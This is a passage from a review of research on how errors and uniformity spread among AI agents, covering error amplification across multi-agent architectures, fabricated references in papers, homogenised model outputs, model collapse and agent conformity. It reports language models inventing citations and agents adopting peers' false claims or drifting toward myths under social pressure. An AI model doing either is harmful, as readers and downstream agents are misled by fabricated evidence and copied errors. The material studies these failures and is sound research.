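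The two studies also differ in that *From Spark to Fire* follows one claim, while *Hallucination Cascade* averages over many. Its average can improve while one important error remains, and 28% of the claims it tracked were errors that passed through a handoff unchanged or got worse. Its set-up includes runs with planted errors. Separate results for those runs could have connected the two findings, but the paper reports none.

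The misread column in the battery study is a natural error, but it would probably spread more like the planted notice, because an agent that reads only the paper has nothing to compare the 12% figure with.

### Error amplification by architecture

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT (2025) compared ways of organising AI agents. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, using nine models and six benchmarks ranging from financial analysis to fixing software. They gave every arrangement the same tools and a matched computing budget. In the independent arrangement, agents work without communicating, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. In the centralised arrangement, a coordinator assigns the work and checks the results. In the decentralised arrangement, agents debate with each other. The hybrid arrangement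 adds some direct contact between agents to the centralised design.

The study's best-known result is that errors were amplified 17.2 times without communication and 4.4 times with a central coordinator. These figures are easy to misread as ratios of wrong answers. They are "trace-level" factors, which estimate from the agents' logs how much extra work results from failures of coordination. The error rate of finished tasks differed far less:

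| Arrangement | Trace-level amplification | Tasks completed successfully | Failed tasks relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |

The last column divides each arrangement's average failure rate by the single agent's. The paper gives slightly higher ratios, about 1.1 to 1.3. Either way, independent agents failed perhaps a fifth more often than a single agent, not 17 times as often.

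The 17.2 figure is also not evidence that agents adopt each other's false claims, because independent agents never read each other's work. This arrangement has no filter between an individual agent's mistake and the final output. The analysis of error types suggests that such a filter helps. Centralised systems contradicted themselves in 9.1% of cases, compared with 16.8% for independent ones, and left out necessary context in 8.3%, compared with 24.1%.

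Kim, Gu and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to predict success from the properties of the AI model, the task and the arrangement of agents. On held-out combinations, it explained about 37% of the variation in success. A much simpler version, using only the AI model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explained 36%. Error amplification had no significant effect of its own (p = 0.658). It appeared to matter more on tasks that a single agent already handles well, but that result was no longer significant after correction for testing many effects at once.

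This is a weak test of whether amplification matters, because the study gave each arrangement one amplification value and used it for all six benchmarks. With only five distinct values, the fitted model cannot easily separate the effect of amplification from other differences between the arrangements. The model was more useful for ranking, and picked the best arrangement for 87% of held-out combinations. The best choice depended heavily on the task. Central coordination raised average performance by 81% on financial analysis, but on a planning game every group arrangement did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

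### Preprints that cite preprints

Claims also pass between agents that never message each other, when one publishes a text that another later reads. In AI research, this often happens through preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. The report on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, circulated for months in 2025 before *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version, and by then many other preprints had built on it.

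If a preprint overstates a result, the papers that cite it can make the claim look well supported, as in the battery case. Human researchers built such citation chains long before language models existed, but agents can extend them much faster.

Outside researchers test some preprints. Several groups tried to reproduce DeepSeek-R1's results within days of its release, which is faster than journal review. Such checks work less well for claims that rest on private data or undisclosed training methods, because outsiders can cite these claims without being able to repeat the work.

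### Invented references

Ordinary false claims are difficult to follow through millions of papers, but invented references are easier to count because a cited work either exists or does not. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in three preprint collections (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. Some real works are missing from every database, so they measured how far the share of untraceable titles had risen above its level before ChatGPT. By August 2025, the increase ranged from 0.21% of references on bioRxiv to 1.91% on SSRN. By extending the trend to the end of the year, they estimated that there were 146,932 invented references in 2025.

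Other counts also show the problem growing, but they differ on its size. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) describes an audit in *The Lancet* that found a fabricated reference in one of every 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. Zhao and colleagues put the excess in PubMed Central at 0.27% of references. Papers there cite about 50 works each, so this would mean roughly one invented reference for every seven papers.

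Differences in method probably explain much of this gap. The *Lancet* audit checked references that carried an identifier and confirmed individual cases. The larger estimate of invented references is inferred from a rise in untraceable titles, some of which may belong to real works. Neither method proves that a language model produced any particular reference, since commercial producers of fake papers also invent references.

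Rates are higher in some fields that use AI heavily. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found invented references in nearly 300 papers from three language-processing conferences held in 2024 and 2025. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), the share of affected papers rose from 0.28% to 2.59% in one year. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 3 invented references in the 2025 proceedings of a large computing education conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings, which is still a small number.

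The evidence is less clear on how widely the problem is spread across papers. Zhao and colleagues found that the increase came mostly from papers in which fewer than a tenth of the references were untraceable, and they reject the idea that a few bad papers are responsible. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) found 13 fabricated references in 50 AI survey papers, all in four of the papers and seven in one. The two findings may be compatible, because a long survey can contain seven fabricated references and still have mostly real ones.

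An invented reference gives a claim what *GhostCite* (2026) calls "an illusion of evidential support", though the claim itself may still be true. Reviewers often miss invented references. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) notes that some submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR had average ratings of 8 out of 10 despite containing fabricated citations. It also describes a report for the Australian government for which the consulting firm Deloitte had to refund A$98,000.

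Existing checks stop only a minority of invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% get past arXiv's moderators, who do not set out to audit reference lists. When bioRxiv preprints were later published in journals, 85% of their untraceable references remained.

Automatic reference checkers do not yet solve the problem. Badalova and Mayr tested five of them on 104 references, 33 of which were faulty. The most sensitive tool caught 32 of the faulty ones but also flagged 36 of the 71 good ones. At the rate estimated for arXiv (0.39%), a tool with these error rates would flag about four invented references and 500 real ones in every 1,000. The test covered only three documents, and many of the false alarms had fixable causes, such as misread PDFs and gaps in databases.

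### The citation loop

An invented reference can become harder to detect once it is published. A citation index adds an entry for the nonexistent work from the paper's reference list. Another author, or an agent checking references, then searches for the title, finds the entry and takes it as proof that the work exists. Each new citation makes the entry look more credible. Zhao and colleagues found references that matched no real publication but already appeared in Google Scholar as works that other papers had cited. The share of such references has risen steeply since 2024 in all four collections they studied.

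Their audit is exposed to the same loop. It accepted a reference as real if Google Scholar consistently showed several papers citing a work with that title. An invented reference that enough authors had copied would therefore pass, so the main estimate is likely to miss the invented references that have spread furthest.

The entries do not prove that later authors copied earlier ones. Two models trained on similar text might separately invent the same plausible title, which would be a shared error rather than propagation. To tell the two apart, a researcher would need to know where each author found the reference. Copying a reference also does not count as adopting it unless the later paper's argument depends on it.

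Zhao and colleagues regard invented titles as the easiest part of a larger problem to detect. A paper can also cite a real work for a claim that the work doesn't make, and a database lookup won't reveal the error. They expect the problem to be worse in policy memos and clinical notes, which have no equivalent of a citation index. Future models may also train on the papers that contain these errors.

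### Pages that agents retrieve

Many agents now search the web before they answer, and other agents wrote some of the pages they find. An error on one of these pages could reach many readers at once through separate agents that all retrieve the page.

The evidence for this last route is much thinner than for invented references. Athni (2026), in *Emerging Risks of AI-to-AI Interactions in Health Care*, writes that agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, blindly reinforced misleading posts, but supports this with a magazine column rather than a measurement. In Athni's main example, which is hypothetical, one agent mislabels a complex fracture as simple on an X-ray, and two others use the label to assign rooms and staff. Neither of the two has looked at the X-ray, and both have adopted the error in the full sense because their decisions depend on it.

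Audits of references cannot show how often something similar happens on the web. To test this directly, researchers could publish a harmless false claim on a few pages, let agents retrieve those pages while working on related questions, then remove the claim and count how many of the agents' conclusions change.

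## Homogenisation of outputs and ideas

Homogenisation is a fall in the variety of what a population of models or their users produces, whether or not it is true. A false claim that spreads from agent to agent makes their texts more alike, but texts can also grow alike without any copying or errors.

Homogenisation and correlated error can each occur without the other. If ten models all name Paris as the capital of France, their answers are homogeneous but harmless. Ten summaries of the battery paper could differ in length, tone and emphasis while all repeating the 12% figure from the misread column. The summaries would score higher than the Paris answers on most measures of variety.

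Homogenisation can mean repetition within one model, similarity between different models, or a narrowing of ideas among the people who use them. Evidence of one is not necessarily evidence of the others. Someone who asks a model a question only once cannot see that it gives similar answers to a million other people who ask the same question.

### The Artificial Hivemind

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how much each model repeats itself and how similar different models' answers are. They collected about 26,000 open-ended questions that real users had put to GPT-4 and selected 100 of them. They drew 50 answers to each question from each of more than 70 models, and reported 25 models in detail. The models chose words at random according to their own probabilities, but a common setting called top-p excluded the least likely words, which together make up about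 a tenth of the probability.

To compare answers, the researchers used a program that turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The similarity of two embeddings a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

It is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have nothing in common.

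In a study by Jiang and colleagues, a single model's repeated answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair, while answers to unrelated questions scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Two models from the Qwen family wrote identical mottos for a self-help page. In the study's best-known example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and the researchers reported two main clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

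They also tried min-p, a method of choosing words that is meant to increase variety. Even then, 61.2% of pairs of answers had a similarity above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues concluded that developers need to fix the problem in training. They also warned that repeated exposure to such answers could make human thought more uniform, but did not measure any effect on people.

### The case against the two clusters

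In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute the example, the comparison with unrelated questions and the proposed remedy. They collected 750 time metaphors from 15 mostly newer models and obtained 2,150 of the original answers from 43 models. A language model then recorded what each answer compared time to.

| Time compared to | 15 mostly newer models | 43 models from the original study |
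|---|---|---|
| A river | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| A weaver or weaving | 13.6% | 3.3% |
| The most common alternative to a river | 18.4% (a sculptor) | 4.5% (a thief) |

Some answers offered several metaphors, so the shares can add up to more than 100%. Both sets have one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, with no second main cluster, which is arguably more concentrated than the original description suggests. Two answers drawn at random from the original set would both mention a river about 81% of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the answers are concentrated, but they tested 11 other topics and found that time was one of the least varied, so this example makes the problem look worse than it usually is.

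Their more important objection is that two answers to the same question share a topic and usually a length and style, so they will be more similar than answers to unrelated questions even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs that answered the same question with different ideas, such as a river and a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8, depending on the method used to separate ideas. The original figure of 61.2% is still two to three times that share, so some of the effect remains.

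The surviving effect is hard to interpret. The stricter comparison includes only pairs with different ideas, but any group of writers, including people, will sometimes have the same idea. The original pairs also came from one model at a time, while the different-idea pairs came from the pooled answers of many models, so a single model's habits of style may explain part of the gap. Neither study measured whether models repeat ideas more than people do, which is what matters. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid volunteers but suspected that AI had written most of the submissions.

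They also showed that changing the prompt can increase variety. Asking for originality, or telling the model to write as a poet known for startling images, spread the embeddings out on most measures across the 12 topics. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the labelling model could classify. However, the effective number of ideas (how many equally common ideas would give the same variety) rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance, and the share of answers that the labelling model could not classify roughly doubled. Rewording therefore makes the most common idea less dominant but may not produce more ideas. The study did not test the quality of the answers.

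### Comparison with people

Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) supply the missing human comparison in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, though for different questions. They used 390 prompts in 13 languages, each already answered by about three volunteers, and drew 50 answers per prompt from each of 23 open-weight models. Answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.857, answers from different models 0.750, and answers from different people 0.657. The fairest comparison, between different models and different people, gives a gap of 0.093. For 245 of the 253 pairs of models, the answers were more alike than those from different people. The eight exceptions all involved very small models that often wrote gibberish in languages other than English.

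Some of this gap may come from style. The models' answers were about four times as long as the volunteers', and chatbots tend to lay out answers in similar ways. Cutting every answer to 500 characters barely changed the gap between one model and several people, but Davey and colleagues did not repeat this check for different models.

*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) reports that models playing the parts of different people wrote less varied metaphors than every human group in the study. Making the models' word choices more random brought their metaphors closer to human variety but made them less fluent.

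The evidence supports a weaker version of the hivemind claim, that models' answers to open questions are more alike than people's and that one model's repeated answers are more alike still. It does not support a general collapse onto one or two ideas. The size of the difference is uncertain because nobody has shown how closely embedding similarity tracks similarity of ideas at this scale.

### Why models from different companies converge

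Developers first train a model to predict a large collection of text, then tune it on example instructions and answers, and often finish by rewarding preferred or correct answers. Many researchers blame the later stages for the loss of variety. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) found that answers in two model families were already very similar after instruction tuning, and that later stages added little further similarity.

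Fortier and colleagues then tuned a base Llama model on about 1,000 examples that taught it how to lay out a metaphor but included no metaphors about time. The model still favoured comparing time to a river. When they added one example comparing time to a sandwich, the model did not use it and wrote about rivers in 48% of its answers. It learned the sandwich metaphor only after five to seven repetitions. They conclude that models pick up such preferences from the text they are first trained on and that tuning brings them out. The experiment covers one small model and five topics, but this conclusion would explain why companies with different tuning methods end up with similar models.

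A wider version of this concern is called algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or very similar ones. Bommasani and colleagues asked in 2022 whether it leads to the same people being rejected everywhere. Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 20% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.8% of good applicants are rejected by all three. If they use the same screening tool, the full 20% are. No employer would notice the difference, because each still makes the same number of mistakes. Likewise, if several laboratories ask similar agents which ideas are worth pursuing, they may all pass over an idea that the agents wrongly dismiss.

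Using models from several companies increases the variety of ideas, but perhaps not by much. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes a test in which models from four companies read published papers and proposed hypotheses to extend them. For papers in materials science, ten hypotheses from a single model were equivalent to 2.9 fully distinct ones, compared with 3.6 when the ten came from ten different models.

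### The loop through training data

Models also learn from text that earlier models wrote, and this can make rare content disappear. Suppose 100 texts describe a subject and only one of them mentions a rare but true fact. A model learns these proportions perfectly and writes 100 new texts, which become the next model's only training data. Each new text has a 1% chance of mentioning the fact, so there is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none of them does. No later model in the chain can then recover it. The chance that the fact has been lost rises to 53% after two rounds and to more than 80% after ten.

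In some of the remaining cases the fact becomes more common than at the start, so its average share stays at 1%. But even then it can still disappear later, and once it disappears it does not return. Real models probably lose rare content faster than this, because settings such as top-p exclude unlikely words.

The fact can never vanish if developers keep the old texts, because the one that mentions it stays in the collection. Suppose the original 100 texts remain, each round adds 100 more, and every model trains on the whole collection. After ten rounds, there is only about a 5% chance that none of the new texts mentions the fact, which would leave one mention in 1,100 texts.

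Shumailov and colleagues (*Nature*, 2024) reported this kind of decline in models trained repeatedly on generated data and called it model collapse. *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025) summarises the result as a progressive loss of performance and diversity that ends in uniform and often meaningless output. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that collapse can be avoided if generated data is added to the real data instead of replacing it.

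Later work has not settled how complete this protection is. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) reviews studies in which errors level off when data accumulates. It also covers a result in which collapse persists with mixed data and an argument that accumulation only delays collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) treats collapse as inevitable when models train only on generated data, and describes a high enough proportion of real data as critical for stability. *SynthSentry* (2026) cites theoretical work suggesting that collapse cuts off the rarest content instead of shrinking everything evenly. It also notes that language models can lose facts while remaining fluent, so a developer who checks only average quality could miss the damage.

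So far, the variety of models' factual claims seems to be growing. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) split 1.7 million answers from 27 models into 70 million claims on 155 topics, and found that variety had increased substantially over three years. Better training methods may have hidden some effect of the feedback loop, but the study shows no general collapse in variety. This complicates Yang and colleagues' view that feedback loops are already making ideas more alike, although their claim covers people as well as models. However, the study also found that large models produced less varied claims than small ones.

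False claims also add variety, so more varied output is not always better. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, avoid this problem by counting only valid answers, explanations and lines of reasoning. They found that leading models often reduce a large set of valid answers to a few standard ones.

### Research topics and writing

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, generated 219,655 research ideas in 155 research areas, using five language models and five ways of organising them as agents. In each run, they gave the agents five related papers and asked for something new. They measured breadth as the average distance between ideas in the same area, where distance is one minus cosine similarity. This distance was 0.554 for the agents' ideas, 7.5% lower than the 0.599 for the human papers they started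 from. Ideas from different language models were almost as close together (0.570). The pattern held in 11 of 12 fields, with mathematics the exception.

The comparison is probably somewhat unfair to the agents. An idea that draws on five papers will tend to fall between them, so a set of such ideas will tend to be less spread out than the papers themselves. People who had to propose ideas from the same five papers might also produce a narrower set. Tang and Yang's other main comparison is less open to this objection, because it uses later human papers that cite at least one of the starting papers. These were further from the starting papers than the agents' ideas were (0.410 against 0.322). But human authors could draw on everything else they knew, and the agents' ideas did not have to hold up in an experiment.

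In the largest field study, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (*Nature*, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers published in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI, and it identified about 311,000. They then took samples of papers with and without AI, and measured how far the most distant paper in each sample lay from the sample's centre. By this measure, the spread of AI papers was 4.63% smaller. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers and received almost five times as many citations.

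The 4.63% figure compares AI papers with other papers, and AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total. It therefore does not show that AI narrowed science as a whole by 4.63%, although the paper's abstract describes it that way. If scientists mainly use AI on topics with plenty of data, AI papers will cover a narrower range even if nobody abandons any other topic. Hao and colleagues found that data availability was a major factor in where scientists used AI, and they acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause. Most of the study period also predates chatbots, so the study is mainly about older methods such as image classifiers. The researchers found a similar pattern in the most recent papers but describe that analysis as preliminary.

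A tool that supplies missing data can instead broaden what scientists study. In July 2021, scientists suddenly gained access to hundreds of thousands of protein structures predicted by AlphaFold2, an AI system from Google DeepMind. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) compared proteins whose structure was previously unknown with proteins that already had one. Basic research on the first group rose by 15% to 40% relative to the second. Because the release was sudden, this is better evidence of cause than a comparison of scientists who chose to use AI with those who did not. However, the paper found no similar shift in early drug development, and unlike a research agent, AlphaFold2 does not suggest what to study.

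There is experimental evidence that writing with a model makes people's texts more alike. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) describes a controlled experiment by Padmakumar and He in which people wrote with help from a model tuned on human feedback. Their texts were less varied as a group, which Padmakumar and He attribute to the model's contributions. This leaves open whether the writers' thinking also changed.

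### When the loss of variety harms knowledge

A narrower range of ideas matters most when nobody yet knows the answer. Suppose exactly one of 20 possible battery additives works, and ten laboratories can each test one. They have a 50% chance of finding it if they all test different additives, but a 5% chance if they all follow the same suggestion and it is no better than a guess.

Good advice does not prevent this loss. Suppose a model correctly gives one additive a 30% chance of working, and the other 19 share the remaining 70% equally. If all ten laboratories test the favourite, they succeed 30% of the time. If one tests the favourite and the other nine each test a different one, the group succeeds 63% of the time. Yet each laboratory maximises its own chance by testing the favourite. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that scoring ideas individually does not reveal this loss,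 because every idea in a narrow set may look good by itself.

The example assumes that one test is conclusive. When results are unreliable, having several laboratories test the same additive helps, and Hao and colleagues acknowledge that overlapping research can improve replication. The best amount of variety therefore depends on how much the laboratories already know and how far they can trust a single result.

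Variety among reviewers also makes it more likely that someone will notice a mistake. If ten readers of the battery paper each have a 10% chance of spotting the misread column, and they look for different things, there is a 65% chance that at least one will spot it, compared with 10% if they all run the same checks in the same way. Ten reviewing agents that examine the paper in the same way would also have only a 10% chance, even if they described it in different words.

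## Conformity among agents

Conformity is when an agent shifts towards a view because others say they hold it, rather than because of new evidence. An agent that reads other agents' messages can change its mind because of their arguments or because of how many of them agree. Suppose one reviewer of the battery paper writes that the author misread a column. Another reviewer can check the column and withdraw its approval because of what it finds. If that reviewer instead reads only that four others have accepted the paper, and accepts it too, it is conforming.

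Following others is sometimes reasonable, since the four approvals may meet Goldman's condition and count as evidence. But an agent that treats four copies of one opinion as four separate opinions will shift its own view too far towards theirs.

### Agreement by averaging

The statistician Morris DeGroot described the simplest model of a group that talks its way to agreement in 1974. Each agent holds a number between 0 and 1, such as its confidence in a claim, and in each round replaces it with a weighted average of the numbers it can see, including its own:

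xᵢ(t + 1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t).

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight that agent i gives to agent j. No weight is negative, and each agent's weights add up to 1.

Suppose agents A, B and C start with confidences of 0.90, 0.60 and 0.30 in the 12% figure. A gives half its weight to its own confidence and a quarter to that of each other agent. B and C each give half to their own and half to A's.

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
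| Start | 0.900 | 0.600 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.675 | 0.750 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.675 | 0.713 | 0.638 |
| Limit | 0.675 | 0.675 | 0.675 |

The agents end above their original average of 0.60 because A has twice as much influence as either of the others. If every agent had the same influence, the average would never change. In either case, no agent moves outside the range of opinions it has seen, and the weights depend on who is speaking, not on what they say. The model does not include any evidence about batteries.

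### Informational cascades

Copying can be the best choice for each agent and still leave the group badly informed. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) gave the classical account in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades*. An informational cascade occurs when a person's best choice, after seeing what earlier people did, is to follow them regardless of their own information.

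Suppose agents decide one after another whether the additive works. Each has a private piece of evidence that points the right way 70% of the time, and each sees the earlier decisions but not the evidence behind them. When the evidence is evenly balanced, an agent follows its own. The first two agents therefore follow their own evidence. If they agree, the third agent copies them, because its own evidence can't outweigh theirs. Since the third agent would have copied them whatever its evidence, its decision adds no information. The fourth agent is therefore in the same position as the third, and so is every agent after it.

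The first two agents are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. Otherwise they disagree, their judgements cancel out, and the next two start afresh. The cascade that forms is therefore wrong 9 times in 58, or about 16% of the time. A cascade of a thousand agents is still wrong that often, whereas the majority of a thousand agents who decided separately would almost certainly be right. Each agent that copies is also what Goldman calls a non-discriminating reflector, because it would have agreed whether or not the claim was true.

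Bikhchandani and colleagues use cascades to explain why mass behaviour is fragile as well as uniform. A thousand matching decisions may rest on two pieces of evidence. If someone then publishes a single contrary result, no more reliable than one agent's private evidence, the lead shrinks from two pieces of evidence to one, and the next agent's own evidence can again change its decision. The cascade would never have formed if the agents had passed on their evidence along with their decisions. Language models can easily write out their reasons, so it matters whether those reasons influence the agents that read them.

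### Responses to a bare number

*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) measured how agents respond to messages that contain no reasons. The study used eight models with 0.5 billion to 9 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. It tested 45 claims, of which 15 were true, 15 were uncertain and 15 were common myths, such as that goldfish have a three-second memory.

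In each exchange, the transcript showed the model as having already stated its confidence in a claim, say 35%. A message then reported another participant's estimate, say 80%, and the model gave an updated figure. Dhayalkar tried every combination of seven starting figures, seven reported figures and four wordings. The experiment produced 73,080 measurements, including those from a control in which the message only asked the model to reconsider.

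If the models averaged, the new figure in this example would lie between 35% and 80%. But between 22% and 68% of updates, depending on the model, fell outside the range between the two starting figures. The models also changed their figures when simply asked to reconsider, which explains much of this. Updates that fell outside the range and went in the opposite direction to this spontaneous change made up 4% to 13% of the total for seven of the models and 38% for the smallest. When the two starting figures were far apart, the models moved away from the other participant's figure in 5% to 24% of exchanges.

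Dhayalkar describes these moves as active repulsion. Some of them have a simpler explanation, because the experimenter chose the starting figure and it may never have matched the model's own estimate. A model that identifies the goldfish claim as a myth might drop from 35% to 5% whatever its peers answer, and the study would count this as moving away from a peer. The results clearly show that the models don't average their figures with their peers', but they are weaker evidence that the models react against their peers.

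### A small drift, repeated

Averaging with equal influence keeps a group's average where it started. Dhayalkar shows what happens if each exchange instead raises the average m by a small constant amount b:

m(T) = min(1, m(0) + Tb).

With a drift of 0.02 per exchange, a group that starts at 0.30 reaches 0.90 after 30 exchanges. A more sceptical group that starts at 0.10 takes 40. If the claim is false, initial scepticism only delays the rise to 0.90. Nobody watching a single exchange would notice a change of two percentage points.

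Dhayalkar turned each model's responses into a table and used it to simulate where the measured drifts lead among 10,000 agents, each of which met one random neighbour per round for 30 rounds. These runs used only four of the claims, two of which were false (that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and that humans use only 10% of their brains).

| Model | Average change per exchange, true claims | Average change per exchange, false claims | Simulated groups on the false claims |
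|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | +0.229 | +0.248 | Believed them |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | +0.100 | +0.096 | Believed them |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | +0.003 | −0.070 | Rejected them |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | +0.069 | −0.025 | Believed them in 83% of runs |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | +0.102 | −0.015 | Believed them in 88% of runs |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | +0.107 | −0.040 | Rejected them |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | +0.187 | −0.088 | Rejected them |
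| Mistral, 7 billion | +0.050 | −0.084 | Rejected them |

The two smallest models drifted upwards by almost the same amount on true and false claims, so their agreement carries no information about the truth. Llama did much better, moving up on true claims and down on false ones. Size doesn't explain the pattern, since the 7-billion Qwen model came to believe the myths and the 3-billion one did not. (The smaller model was hardly a good judge, because real groups of it also ended up doubting that water expands when it freezes.)

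The constant-drift formula cannot explain the results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model or Gemma 3. Their average drift on false claims was slightly downward, yet their groups came to believe the two myths. The averages give equal weight to all 15 myths and every starting confidence level, whereas the simulations used two myths and depended mostly on the drift at the confidence levels the group held. For example, if agents drift up when their confidence is below 75% and down when it is above, the group will settle near 75% wherever it starts. Real groups of 12 agents behaved more like this. After eight rounds, their confidence in the false claims averaged 73% for the Qwen model and 79% for Gemma 3, well short of certainty. Mistral's groups finished at 47%, which is closer to indecision than to rejection.

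Wording also changed the result. Simulated groups of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model ended with an average confidence of 0.61 when every message presented its figure as a guess, but 0.30 when every message presented the same figure as certain. Giving more weight to confident sources would not generally produce this pattern, so it looks like a quirk of how the model responds to certain phrases.

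### Social pressure

In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) studied agents that give each other reasons as well as answers. They ran 9,600 communities, usually of 32 agents over eight rounds, with each community built on one of four models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemma 3n, Qwen3.5-9B or Llama 3.1 8B). In each round, every agent answered a question with two options and sent its neighbours its answer and main reason in two sentences. The questions were either competition mathematics problems or political statements to agree or disagree with. Each agent played a different person for the political statements and had seen the solution to a different example for the mathematics problems. The prompts labelled some neighbours as sources the agent tends to agree with and others as sources it tends to disagree with.

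The researchers borrowed a model from physics that describes how neighbouring magnets line up. An agent feels pressure from its own leaning and from its neighbours, and it usually, but not always, gives the answer that relieves the pressure:

P(agent i answers yes) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ʰ), where h = gᵢ + β Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ sⱼ.

The agent's own leaning is gᵢ, and β is the strength of social influence. Each neighbour's answer sⱼ is +1 for yes and −1 for no, and Jᵢⱼ is +1 for a friendly neighbour and −1 for an unfriendly one. When β is 0.8, an agent that leans towards no (gᵢ = −1) says yes 27% of the time if it has no neighbours. That share rises to 80% if it has three friendly neighbours who all say yes, but is only 45% if one of the three says no.

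El and colleagues predicted agents' next answers much better by fitting separate weights for friendly and unfriendly neighbours. Accuracy was 75% to 86%, on a scale where always guessing that an agent will keep its answer scores 50%. The fitted weights also showed that in six of the eight combinations of model and question type, agents moved towards even the neighbours they were supposed to disagree with, though less than towards friendly ones.

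Discussion usually helped on the mathematics problems, where more majorities switched from wrong to right than from right to wrong with all four models. On political statements, three of the four models drifted to the right. The share of communities with a right-leaning majority rose from 75% to 96% for Gemma, from 52% to 67% for Qwen and from 30% to 37% for GPT-4o-mini, while Llama's barely changed. These figures come from 12 statements. Agreeing was the left-leaning answer for half of them, so a general tendency to agree would not look like a political shift. The drift isn't an error, since the statements have no agreed right answer, but discussion did add a slant to the agents' initial views.

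El and colleagues attribute the gains in mathematics to the influence of agents with the right answer. In their fitted model, a friendly neighbour with the right answer had more influence than one with the wrong answer. This would mean that agents were learning from arguments, or doing something close to it.

Fukushima (2026), in *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, reanalysed the same logs and disagreed. After counting the right and wrong messages each agent received, and allowing for the fact that answers to the same question are related, Fukushima found that right messages carried no detectably greater weight than wrong ones in any of the four models. For GPT-4o-mini, the ratio of the two weights was 1.06, with a 95% confidence interval from just under 1.00 to 1.11. The agents' own tendencies clearly mattered.

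This suggests that the mathematics groups improved through the same kind of process that led other groups to believe myths. If every agent leans slightly towards the right answer in every round, the group can overturn a wrong majority even when right and wrong messages are equally persuasive. A lean towards a wrong answer spreads the error in the same way. However, the agents had little chance to persuade each other with arguments, because their messages were two sentences long and the prompts told them to give a gut answer to each problem without working through it.

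### Message capacity and the wording of claims

Fukushima also ran new groups of 32 agents to test whether a lower message capacity, the number of other agents' messages an agent reads in each round, protects a group from error. If agents lean towards the right answer on their own, a wrong majority should sway them less when they read fewer of its messages.

The study first tested a single Llama 3.1 8B agent with 31,824 queries about climate claims. Its answers closely fitted a weighted count of the messages for each side, in which each message counted for less as the total number grew. With k messages, the weight of each was proportional to 1/(1 + 0.9k), so ten unanimous messages had only about 1.9 times the influence of one. The agent applied the same discount whether or not the messages were independent.

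Fukushima used these measurements to predict that groups would stop reaching a wrong consensus once agents read fewer than about 6.4 of the 31 other agents' messages. This prediction was recorded in advance, and it failed. Across 1,414 runs, the right answer won less than half the time from every starting point. Even when 24 of the 32 agents started with the right answer, it won only 28% to 45% of runs, depending on how many messages the agents read. Reading fewer messages helped groups that began mostly wrong, but it only reduced their rate of wrong consensus from 98% to 75%.

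The estimated weights of the messages were accurate. The error came from the agent's lean before it read any messages, which varies from claim to claim. The average lean was equivalent to a 72% chance of the right answer on the calibration claims, but only 54% to 63% on the four claims in the group experiment. That was too little to offset the messages for the wrong side, which had more influence than those for the right side.

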